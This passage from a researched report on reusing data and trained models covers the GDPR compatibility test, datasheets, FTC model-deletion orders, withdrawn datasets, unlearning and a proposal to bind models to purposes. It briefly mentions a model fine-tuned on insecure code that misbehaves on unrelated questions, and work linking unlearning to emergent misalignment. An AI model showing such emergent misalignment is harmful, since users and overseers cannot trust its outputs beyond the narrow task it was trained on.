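| Whisper in clinics | In the EU, yes (F) | Model: no, still transcription (F) | No (J) | Partly: OpenAI's advice against high-risk uses (J) | Transcribing research interviews (F) |
| Model fine-tuned on insecure code | No: not data about people (J) | Model: yes (F) | No (J) | Partly: a hint of what to test (J) | Questions unrelated to code (F) |
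| Epic's first sepsis model | Not the GDPR: US patients (F) | Data: yes; model: no (F) | Yes, with a probable pass (J) | Yes: the label (J) | A test at Michigan (F) |
| **No failure shown** | | | | | |
| Epic's second sepsis model | Not the GDPR: US patients (F) | Data: yes; model: no (F) | Yes, with a probable pass (J) | No mismatch: each system's own patients (J) | Nothing: it beat the first model at four health systems (F) |
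| Covid model in 12 US hospitals | Unclear: public images (J) | Data: yes (F) | No: research presumption (J) | False alarm: mixed sources (J) | Nothing: it did well on outside images (F) |
| Foresight | Yes (F) | Disputed (F) | No, if it counts as research (J) | No obvious mismatch (J) | Nothing: no outsider has tested it (F) |
| Streams | Yes (F) | Disputed (F) | Yes, if testing an app is a new purpose (J) | Not relevant: a formula, not a trained model (F) | Nothing: the regulator didn't assess the alerts (F) |

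These are well-known cases and not a random sample, so the table can't show how often a check would succeed. The fifth column probably also makes a check look more effective than it would have been, because it is much easier to see which fact mattered once somebody has found the fault.

### What the legal test would have done

The compatibility test would probably not have stopped any of the six failures. Two were academic research, which the law presumes compatible. The test would not have applied to another two, because insecure code isn't personal data and a clinic that transcribes speech with Whisper is using it for its original task.

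Catching the failures of the cost forecast and the first sepsis model would have required a test. The forecast used insurance claims, which insurers keep to pay for care, to find patients who needed more care. The two purposes are closely linked, and the expected consequence for patients was extra help. A careful assessor might have asked whether some groups would get less help than others, but could only have answered by comparing the scores with the patients' health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did years later.

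Epic's two sepsis models show the problem most clearly. Both were trained on records that hospitals had made while treating patients, and hospitals used both to warn staff about sepsis, so their purpose assessments could have been mostly the same. Yet the first model missed most of the patients with sepsis at Michigan, and the second did much better.

Streams and Foresight did face legal objections, but these concerned patients' rights, which the rule exists to protect. If the objections were treated as predictions of wrong answers, they would count as false alarms so far, although Foresight may still turn out to have faults.

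Regulators have also rarely punished anyone over the compatibility test. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (Biega, 2023) found only one case citing Article 6(4) in a public list of GDPR enforcement, and the controller in that case hadn't carried out an assessment.

Data protection rules can make failures harder to find. Biega and Finck point out that collecting fewer sensitive details makes it harder for companies to check whether their products treat groups fairly. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital's records included race.

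### When a purpose is too broad to compare

Biega, a computer scientist, asks how much of the compatibility test software could do. The example is a film service that wants to use its users' ratings of some genres to recommend a new one. Biega tried two ways to measure the link between the old and new purposes, using 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people.

The first measure is the share of one genre's films that also belong to another. It linked children's films to animation at 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would support recommending children's films to adults who like animation. It also gave 0.34 for recommending adventure films or comedies, some of which would be unsuitable, to viewers of children's films. No law or guideline sets the score at which two purposes become compatible.

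The second measure is based on whether people who rate one genre highly also tend to rate the other highly. Drama and romance scored 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. This is closer to what users might expect, but some people rate everything highly, which distorts the figures.

Neither measure works when the task itself changes, for example from recommending films to guessing viewers' ages. Biega suggests that without a method suited to the new task, a controller should perhaps assume the purposes are incompatible. Most of the failures in the table involve a bigger change than a new film genre, so software probably could not have measured the link.

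Biega also argues that companies usually word their purposes too broadly to compare them with a new one. Google's list for account holders included "Provide our services" and "Develop new services". The first could cover almost any computation, so a company that changed what it predicted might never reach the compatibility test. A hospital that collected records "to provide healthcare" could say that a sepsis model, a cost forecast and a staffing model all served the original purpose. But very narrow wording would make every reuse incompatible, and technical wording would confuse the people whose consent the company needs. As a compromise, Biega suggests writing two descriptions, a plain one for users and a technical one for judging reuse.

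More radically, Biega proposes treating some changes as repurposing even when the task stays the same. These would include a new algorithm, a merger of two datasets, and a marked change in the people whose data the system uses. Controllers would monitor accuracy, user satisfaction and performance on tasks outside the stated purpose, and a specialist would reassess compatibility after a large change.

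This proposal would add accuracy to a test that now leaves it out, and it might have prompted Epic's customers to check the first sepsis model as their patients changed. But Biega mainly worries that users may not expect a system to behave differently, and improvements can surprise them as much as errors. A patient whose sepsis the model missed had probably never heard of the model and expected nothing from it. The proposal would also miss a model that had always performed poorly.

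### Whether the record existed, and who read it

A written record would have shown the mismatch in three of the six failures in the table and given part of the warning in the other three. This assumes that the record existed and was accurate, and that somebody read it.

A purpose check might have caught the misuse of the children's X-rays, depending on which copy of the dataset a developer used. The dataset's own web page, *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images* (Kermany, 2018), names a women and children's hospital in Guangzhou but gives no ages, so a developer would have had to guess them from the hospital's name. The undated card for another copy, Hugging Face's *chest xray pneumonia*, gives the patients' ages as one to five. The original page restricts the images to research, but this would not have stopped the 16 Covid papers that used them,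 because they were research.

The labels were even more poorly documented. Of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, 32 used public datasets. In 27 of those, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the labels were biased, because the diagnoses came straight from whoever made the dataset. Anyone could upload an image to many of these public collections, so a "Covid" label might be based on a laboratory test or on the uploader's opinion.

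Even a thorough record can hide a problem if it describes a dataset only as a whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises the documentation of XTREMESPEECH, a dataset covering four countries and four languages. But the labels in the Kenyan part had an agreement score of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A developer building a tool for Kenya could read the documentation carefully and still choose unreliable data.

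The people who fill in these records may not know why the questions are asked. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes interviews in which 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from the datasheet. They didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, a main reason for asking them, and often had trouble putting the needs of the data's users first.

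### An experiment with datasheets

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants were mostly employees and students, with an average of 3.5 years' experience. Each got the same brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces in its shops and, later, to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour.

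Each participant also got 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who looked white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet stating that the photographs reflected the mostly white and male users of the website they came from, and that the people shown might not have agreed to have them published. Everyone had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the data, thinking aloud as they worked.

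Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is suggestive, but the groups were small. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still favor the datasheet group by at least this much about 15% of the time.

Other details make an effect more plausible. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet, and four first raised an issue while reading it. The one who never opened it raised no issue even when Boyd asked directly. Four participants, all of whom had the datasheet, considered replacing the dataset. Replacing the dataset is the decision most likely to prevent a failure, although the experiment wasn't designed to measure it.

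Most of the issues concerned rights, such as privacy and the danger of a false accusation. The problem closest to a performance failure was the lack of variety among the faces, and the groups hardly differed in how often they raised it. By Boyd's count, five people with a datasheet and four without one mentioned it unprompted. The lack of variety was easy to see in the photographs, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was already on many people's minds. A billing code that stands in for sepsis is much harder to spot, so a record might make more difference there.

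One engineer did use the datasheet to foresee a technical fault. He read that every face was centred in its image and realised that faces in security camera footage would not be.

All 12 participants without a datasheet named at least one issue once Boyd started asking questions. Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about potential problems could help a lot, and this would take far less work than a new form.

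Developers can also look up what went wrong with similar products. Farsight, a tool for people who build AI applications, finds news of such incidents. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a newer tool that ranks past incidents by how closely their technical features, operation and users match those of a planned product. A hospital planning an X-ray model today might find the failed Covid models this way, but the teams that built them in 2020 had no such examples.

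To find out whether records prevent failures, researchers would need to track documented and undocumented models in use and count the failures in each group. Boyd's experiment measured only what engineers noticed in a session of about an hour.

### What testing found, and what it needed

Testing exposed five of the six failures, and reviewers found the sixth by reading papers. This is partly a selection effect, because the table would not include a failure that nobody tested for. The tests also often came late. The Michigan team, for example, published its results three years after Epic released its first sepsis model.

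The testers who succeeded, the Michigan researchers and Obermeyer and colleagues, knew what to check because they had found out which label the developer had used. A record of the label would have given any hospital the same reason to compare the scores with another measure, and the hospital could have read it before buying the software.

Developers can sometimes test a dataset before they train anything on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with shortcut detectors, models that each respond to one irrelevant feature, such as image sharpness. If a detector can tell the Covid X-rays from the non-Covid ones better than chance, a model trained on those X-rays could use the same feature. A record showing that the two groups came from different places would be a good reason to run this test.

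A test result can also be hard to interpret. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* reports a Covid model with an AUC of 92.5% on images held back from its own data, but 83.9% and 79.8% on two outside sets. On the first set, the model was right 77.0% of the time, compared with an average of 52.4% for seven radiologists. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night might find a model with an AUC of 79.8% useful, while another might find it worse than its own staff. Neither can call the model a failure until it has decided how good the model needs to be, which depends on how serious a mistake would be.

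### A one-page reuse record

Most of the questions a developer should ask before reusing data already exist, but they are spread across Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the AI Act's data rules, datasheets, and the consent codes in genetics repositories. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) recommends adding a few security questions to the datasheet instead of writing a new form, and the same approach could work for reuse. The result should be short. Three of Boyd's participants opened the datasheet, exclaimed at its length and looked at something else before returning to it.

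The table below combines these questions with five more, on population, label, setting, the consequences of error and the first test to run. The illustrative answers are for a team in 2020 that wants to use the children's X-rays as a comparison group for its Covid model. Nobody has tested the form on a real project.

| Question | Origin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the data, and why? | Datasheet, AI Act | A Guangzhou hospital took the X-rays during routine care. Researchers labelled them to train a pneumonia detector. |
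| What uses do the terms allow? | Coded use terms | Research only |
| What is the new use, and how close is it to the old one? | Article 6(4) | Detecting Covid in adults. Close: both models look for lung disease. |
| What would the people concerned expect? | Article 6(4) | Treatment. The dataset's page doesn't say what the hospital told parents. |
| How sensitive are the data? | Article 6(4) | Very: children's health |
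| What could happen to these people? | Article 6(4) | Little: nobody will use the model to make decisions about these children. |
| What are the safeguards? | Article 6(4) | Random patient numbers, research-only terms |
| **Population**, old and new | Added | Old: ages one to five, one hospital. New: adults. **Mismatch** |
| **Label**, old and new | Added | Old: pneumonia or normal, judged by doctors from the image. New: Covid or not, often from a swab test. **Mismatch** |
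| **Setting**, old and new | Added | Old: all X-rays taken from front to back. New: hospitals usually do this only for patients too ill to stand. **Possible mismatch** |
| **Cost of error** | Added | A missed patient may infect a ward. A false alarm may put an uninfected patient among infected ones. |
| **First test** | Added | Adults with other kinds of pneumonia, at the hospital that will use the model |

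A data protection officer who read only the first seven answers would probably let the project go ahead. The population row alone should stop the team from using the children as its only comparison group. The setting row comes from a warning by Roberts and colleagues that a model may learn to treat the angle from which staff X-ray very sick people as a sign of severe disease.

This version of the form benefits from hindsight. A team that had only the dataset's own page would have had to write "unknown, probably children" under population, and might have carried on anyway. The form would need a rule for unknown entries, such as not combining the data with data from another group until someone finds out the ages.

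The record could also lead to too much caution. The record for the Covid model in 12 US hospitals would have shown a similar mixture of sources, and a manager who treated every mismatch as a prohibition would have rejected the model. It is more sensible to treat a mismatch as a sign that the test in the last row is needed, though a small team may not have access to the patients required for the test.

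Researchers could test whether the form helps on past projects whose results are already known, about half of them failures. They would give some engineers the completed form and others the usual documentation, hide the results from both groups, and ask them to predict which models had failed. To avoid hindsight, someone who didn't know the results would have to fill in the forms, using only what was public when each project began. The researchers should count the working models each group rejected as well as the failures it missed, because an engineer who rejected every model would miss no failures.

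## What can be done once a model has been trained on data it should not have used?

A developer may skip the purpose check or get it wrong, and people may already be using the model by the time anyone notices. Regulators can fine the developer or order it to delete the data or the model. The creators of a dataset can withdraw it, and engineers can try to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model.

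### When a model counts as anonymous

Under the GDPR, what can be done with such a model depends largely on whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), at the request of Ireland's regulator. A model stores numbers rather than readable records, but people can sometimes recover training data from those numbers. The EDPB therefore treats a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. The regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

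Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate that person's voice. For others, it depends on what the model stores and who can use it. The water company's credit score might depend on a few dozen weights for pitch, pauses and speed of speech, and nobody could reconstruct a phone call from those. Its speech recogniser would have millions of weights and might reproduce a caller's name. A model that anyone can download also has to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use.

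The developer has to document all this, and if the regulator can't confirm the claim, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB expects developers to test for several attacks, including membership inference. Membership inference rarely identifies single documents, so a developer can easily report that the test found almost nothing. However, the EDPB treats a passed test only as evidence of resistance to that particular attack.

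### Who may go on using the model

Suppose the water company trains its recogniser without any legal basis, and the finished model can reproduce callers' names.

If the company itself uses the model, the regulator decides case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. An order to delete the callers' data would also stop the company from processing that data in the model. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the recogniser, the regulator counts the breach against the company when weighing those interests against the callers'.

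If a bank buys the recogniser for its own phone line, the bank is responsible for its own processing. The regulator will look at whether the bank checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. The greater the risk to the callers, the more thorough the check should be. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't regard that declaration as conclusive.

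The outcome changes if the water company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR covers only the processing of personal data, so it does not apply to running an anonymous model, and the EDPB concludes that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation. The bank would still need a legal basis for handling its own customers' voices, but the way the water company trained the model would not count against the bank.

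This favours the wrong project, because the credit score would probably count as anonymous more easily than the recogniser, even though only the score clearly failed the compatibility test. Anonymity depends on whether information about the callers can leak out, but the callers mainly object to what the company learned from them and sold. UK Biobank's volunteers had the same complaint about insurers.

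A regulator can still act against the water company for the original training, and the corrective measures the EDPB lists include erasing the model. Some national laws go further, and the EDPB mentions an Italian rule that nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection law. The EDPB's opinion covers only training that lacked a legal basis and expressly leaves out the compatibility test. But its reasoning about anonymous models would presumably apply to a breach of purpose limitation too, since it depends on whether the GDPR applies at all.

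How many models count as anonymous therefore depends on the definition of personal data. A narrower definition would let more models qualify without any change to the models themselves. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, welcomes the withdrawal of the proposal to narrow the definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

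### Orders to delete a model

The EDPB treats erasure of a whole model as a last resort. A regulator should first consider erasing only the unlawfully processed data or letting the developer retrain the model, and should weigh the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, and technical and financial feasibility. Velli (2024) notes that erasing data from a model may be technically complex, so a regulator is more likely to have to choose between deleting everything and deleting nothing.

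The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered several companies to delete models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company must give up something it gained by breaking the law. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had misrepresented how it would use information from a Facebook app. The FTC's 2019 order against the firm already covered "any algorithms or equations" derived from the data, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

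The best-known order concerns Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition automatically for users outside three US states and the EU, and that it had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The company settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any model "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

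Rohit Chopra, then an agency commissioner, called this an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in earlier privacy cases, but both had kept the algorithms they built with the data.

The United States has no general purpose limitation rule for companies, but Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and a company that says it will use people's data for one purpose and then uses it for another may be deceiving them. This works like purpose limitation as long as the company has made a clear promise. It is much harder to accuse a company of deception if its privacy policy reserves the right to train anything on its users' photos.

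In 2022 the FTC used a different law against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected data from children on a weight-management programme without their parents' permission. The fault was in the collection, not a change of purpose. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete any models built with that data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

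Checking whether a company has obeyed a deletion order is difficult. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report a year later, which the FTC said it would publish. The order lasts at least 20 years, during which the FTC can demand records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. But it does not require an independent expert to inspect the company's computers, so a false statement could be punished only if someone found the surviving model.

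### OkCupid's photos

In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken its own privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million users' photos, with location data, and had not restricted what the recipient could do with them. It also alleged that the companies had taken steps to conceal this since September 2014.

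The recipient was Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai's founder wrote in 2014 that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC began investigating after a New York Times article in 2019.

The settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how and why they use personal data. The FTC did not impose a fine because it has no power to do so for this kind of violation. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the settlement also lacks the compliance programme found in many earlier orders. The announced terms do not bind Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing.

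Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, it told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them and had not shared the data. It did not say how long the models had been in use. Twelve years after the transfer, they may have had little commercial value left.

### What happens to a withdrawn dataset

A dataset's creators can also act without a regulator, by taking it offline. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied 946 papers that cited three collections of images of people, or datasets and models derived from them. The creators of two of the three had withdrawn them in 2019 after critics objected to how they had gathered the images and how others used them. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about ten million pictures of 100,000 people, supposedly celebrities, though many simply had to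 be online for work. DukeMTMC consisted of video recorded on Duke University's campus. This is what Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), found afterwards:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on two public sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets that still offered the original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
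| Uses in 2020 papers, in a sample of about a fifth | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the last row to all the papers that cited the datasets suggests roughly 270 and 370 uses in the year after the withdrawal. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds because they had no way to find every derived dataset and looked mainly at published research, so a company using the data would not appear.

Copies often served a new purpose. DukeMTMC was made for tracking several people across several cameras, but researchers more often used DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version made for recognising the same person in different images. Of the 41 derived datasets and models the team identified for the three collections, 21 made possible a new application that raised ethical concerns.

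The withdrawals also removed information that users needed. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, but the licence disappeared with the website. Only three of the 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset had kept the non-commercial restriction. Microsoft told a journalist it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through an official channel. Someone who downloaded a copy could easily have missed that anything was wrong.

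Some researchers kept using the MS-Celeb-1M face dataset even though they knew Microsoft had removed it. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that after the removal, a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version as training data for a 2019 conference challenge. The paper's own experiments used that version to get realistic results about the effect on the people pictured. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that other researchers had built new datasets from the same images to test whether face recognition treats groups fairly.

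Retracted science poses the same problem, though the risk is wrong answers rather than lost privacy. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about one in three of them. In 79% of the confirmed cases, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a model trained on it could learn a discredited result without the correction.

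### Removing data from a finished model

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it. This is easy with a very simple model. Suppose the water company predicts that its next call will last six minutes, the average of five earlier calls, and a caller whose call lasted ten minutes wants it removed. The five calls lasted 30 minutes in total, so the other four lasted 20, and the new average is five minutes, exactly what the company would have got if it had never recorded her call.

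Data can't simply be subtracted from a trained language model, because each adjustment during training depends on the ones before it. The sure way to remove the data is to retrain the model without it, which for a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, according to *Unlearning Imperative* (2025). Researchers therefore look for ways to approximate the retrained model. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) studies how close an engineer can get to it with only the original trained model, the data to remove and a small sample of the remaining training data.

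The results of unlearning are hard to verify. *Unlearning Imperative* warns that models can still reproduce names, addresses or medical notes after their apparent removal. The ideal check would compare the altered model with one trained without the data, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of training that second model. People trying to prove that a developer used their text also lack a model trained without it for comparison. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues the point stated in its title, and *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning" for language models. Removal may also have side effects, since *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that links narrow unlearning to emergent misalignment.

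Unlearning best suits a request from one person. *SoK* (2025) explains that Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand the erasure of their data if, for example, the controller processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. If the beekeeper made such a request, an engineer might use unlearning to make the model less likely to repeat her post. There would be little point in removing posts one by one if the developer had no right to any of the forum's posts, or to most of the model's training data.

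### Deterrence and repair

These remedies undo little of the harm already done. A deletion order stops the company from using its own copy any further, but it doesn't reverse a loan refusal or recall a photo that somebody else has downloaded. The remedies also don't address inaccurate models as such.

Fines and deletion orders are useful mainly for deterring other companies, and that depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a firm expects to earn $10 million from a model trained on its customers' photos, and regulators discover one such breach in ten. A fine of $1.5 million, the amount Kurbo paid, would cost the firm $150,000 on average. To make the project unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $100 million. A deletion order takes away only the model's future earnings, so it costs the firm little if discovery takes years. Adding a fine based on past earnings would help, but neither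 penalty has much effect if regulators catch almost nobody.

Regulators often depend on outsiders to find these breaches. A newspaper article started the OkCupid investigation, and Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M days after two critical reports. Regulators can instead step in before training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission did this with the plan to train on private messages, so there was no model to delete or sworn statement to check.

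## Should a trained model be tied to a purpose as well?

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, purpose limitation no longer applies to a model that counts as anonymous, and orders to delete a model usually come years after its first use. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, proposes a rule that would tie the model itself to a purpose, even if it contains no personal data. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in a law journal in 2025.

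### From a psychiatric ward to an insurer

In their main example, researchers at a public university hospital want to detect depression and anxiety disorders from people's voices. Psychiatric patients volunteer recordings and medical records, which the researchers anonymise. The project succeeds, and nobody can recover a patient's data from the finished model. An insurer could then benefit from the project in two ways:

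- The hospital sells it the model, and the insurer runs the model on recordings from its telephone hotline.
- The hospital gives it the anonymised dataset, and the insurer trains its own model, perhaps after adding other data.

The GDPR does not restrict transferring the model or the dataset, because neither contains personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank's dealings with insurance firms as a sign that transferring the dataset is a realistic route. According to *AI models*, heise online's interview with the two, a company already offers employers software for a related use, recognising depressed job applicants by voice.

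Under the proposal's definition for the first route, people may train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Under its definition for the second, a developer may train on a dataset only if it can prove why the data were originally collected, and if the model serves that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this duty to trace the data "backward accountability". It would apply to anonymous data too, from the moment a developer starts training on them.

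Backward accountability would require a firm that bought the water company's recordings to compare its own project with the company's reason for recording the calls. The GDPR doesn't currently require this.

Before training a model, developers would also have to consider how others might use it, including in ways the developers don't intend. If they found a high-risk use, they would have to register the model in a public database. Registration would cover models that somebody could use for a purpose on the AI Act's high-risk list, models that could affect very many people, for instance through office software, and powerful models that anyone can download. The hospital would have to register its depression model because an employer could use it to screen applicants. The European Commission's AI Office could then check whether later uses fit the registered purpose.

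### Why control the model and not its use?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's argument has five steps:

1. Developers can sometimes train a model on personal data in such a way that the model contains none.
2. The GDPR then covers the training, and it covers the use of the model on a particular person, but it doesn't cover storing, copying or selling the model in between.
3. The model can reveal sensitive facts about people who were never in the data. For example, a model trained on 1,000 users of a social network can estimate whether user 1,001 drinks too much.
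4. Those people can't protect themselves when somebody uses the model on them. Applicants for insurance usually have to consent or go without a policy. The insurer may also build the depression model into a larger one that outputs only a price, which leaves no depression score for anyone to find.
5. The law should therefore control the model before anyone uses it.

The first step is true only of some models, as the EDPB's opinion makes clear. The second and third steps are well supported. Funta and Kohlenz, who cite the proposal, agree that existing legal doctrine doesn't adequately address the reuse of trained models.

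The fourth step is more doubtful. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a lawyer could argue that the applicant's consent is invalid and that the insurer is already breaking the law. If so, the problem is weak enforcement, and a new rule would need enforcing too. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that individual rights are the wrong tool, because people can't see how a model has passed from one company to another, and each person's loss is small and hard to prove. This is a good reason to make a regulator responsible. But a regulator would also struggle to find a depression model inside an insurer's pricing software unless the sale had left a record.

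Even if the first four steps are right, the law could restrict the use instead of the model. Some legal scholars want regulation to concentrate on specific high-risk applications, not on the pre-trained model. For example, a ban on insurers inferring illness from voices would apply wherever the model came from. The two definitions would not rule out every such use. Suppose an insurer pays 5,000 people to record themselves and tells them that it will use the recordings to price policies. The data and the model have the same purpose, so the insurer satisfies both definitions, but an applicant with depression still pays more.

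In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, a German article on the same proposal, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) can deal with this case because they also require the purpose to be legitimate. A public body would decide which purposes are legitimate, and that decision would protect the applicant. Tying the model to its data protects the hospital's volunteers, who agreed to help psychiatric patients and might otherwise find that they had helped an insurer charge those patients more.

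### Who would decide, and how narrowly?

In the German article, a democratically controlled body would choose the permitted purposes, rather than the people in the training data, because the model may affect everyone else. An EU supervisory board would issue guidance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that this is not radical, because the European Health Data Space (EHDS) already lists permitted and forbidden purposes for health data. They leave their own list to later work, and were still developing the criteria for registering and restricting models when they gave a talk in Oxford in June 2025 (Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff 2025).

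They also haven't settled whether a new purpose must be the same as the old one or only compatible with it. Their definition for models is strict, but elsewhere they refer to compatible purposes. They reject the five factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR as too vague and prefer the detail of the EHDS. But the EHDS doesn't resolve this question, because its rules don't involve comparing a new purpose with the old one.

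How much the rule would prevent depends on how narrowly developers have to describe their purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give "medical care" as an example of a purpose. Reusing a forecast of patients' costs to choose who gets extra help could count as medical care, and so could both of Epic's sepsis models. Narrower purposes would prevent more reuse. If the packing plant had registered its model for "grading potato skins", the seed company could not have used it to look for viruses. The two definitions aren't limited to personal data, so read literally they cover potato data, which the GDPR does not. The rule would also stop a security firm from putting its model for writing insecure code on a customer help page.

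In both cases the rule would prevent a performance failure by forbidding the new use, without any test of whether the model worked, so it would also forbid new uses that worked well. Biega and Finck describe a trade-off between honesty and flexibility in stating purposes. It would be more severe for models, because a developer that described its plans precisely would give up every later market for its model.

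### Would it block useful reuse?

Suppose a neurologist in Porto thinks the depression model might also detect early signs of Parkinson's disease, which can change how people speak. The patients gave their recordings for research on psychiatric diagnosis, so the strict definition seems to rule out this use. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has made a similar objection to applying purpose limitation to large-scale data analysis, which is valuable because it finds patterns, and therefore uses, that nobody could have predicted.

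Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that they don't want to restrict exploration. Basic research would count as a valid purpose, but a model that came out of it would need a new review before anyone used it in practice. The neurologist could therefore probably test her idea but would need approval before using the model on patients. This is a reasonable answer, and the review would be a good time to ask for evidence of accuracy, although the proposal doesn't require any. The review could delay use by months if it took as long as getting an EHDS permit.

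Biega and Finck warn that if a research exemption covers only separate research teams, organisations have a reason not to mix researchers with other staff, even where a mixed team would do better.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect their rule to encourage beneficial AI, because patients would be more willing to volunteer data if they knew what the resulting models could be used for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, similarly argues that purpose limitation for data leaves innovators enough room to adapt the requirements to their own projects. The trust argument is plausible, particularly after UK Biobank, but it is a prediction.

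The German article also defends strict control with the overly broad claim that AI's benefits are still speculative in most areas, while its harms are proven. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, was a clear improvement on the first. A rule that delayed it would have made patients wait longer for the better model, and a sensible review would take that into account.

### Models that anyone can download

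Under the proposal, developers could still publish models, but they would have to state a purpose, which would bind everyone who used, changed or republished the model. Developers of registered models would need the regulator's permission before publishing. The regulator could instead require hosted access, under which people send questions to the developer's computers and never receive the model itself. The hospital could then turn the insurer away and still let independent researchers examine the model.

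Hosted access is the most enforceable part of the proposal, but it works only if nobody has published the model yet. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that developers can hardly withdraw or correct a model once it has spread. For example, models trained on a Microsoft face dataset were still available after Microsoft withdrew the dataset. A regulator could fine a hospital that broke the rule, but it would be unlikely to find every copy on private computers, some outside the EU.

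In the heise online interview, Ruschemeier says that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they need a certain infrastructure and can't appear everywhere at once. This is true of training the largest models, but much less true of a small voice classifier, which a company could run on an ordinary laptop.

She also concedes that there is no constitutional basis for regulating anonymous data as such. A state has to show a risk before it restricts people's freedom, and anonymous data don't generally imply one. This is a serious problem for the second definition, which covers anonymous data. In the interview, she makes the narrower suggestion that large technology companies should have to prove where their training data came from. Mühlhoff adds that people who publish open data should use licences that limit what the data can be used for.

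### What would be left for general-purpose models?

The proposal would restrict general-purpose models most. The German article would apply purpose limitation to those that the AI Act classes as posing a "systemic risk", a category based largely on the computing power used in training. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say this would rule out models with an open-ended purpose. They instead want a democratically agreed list of permitted purposes, users and settings.

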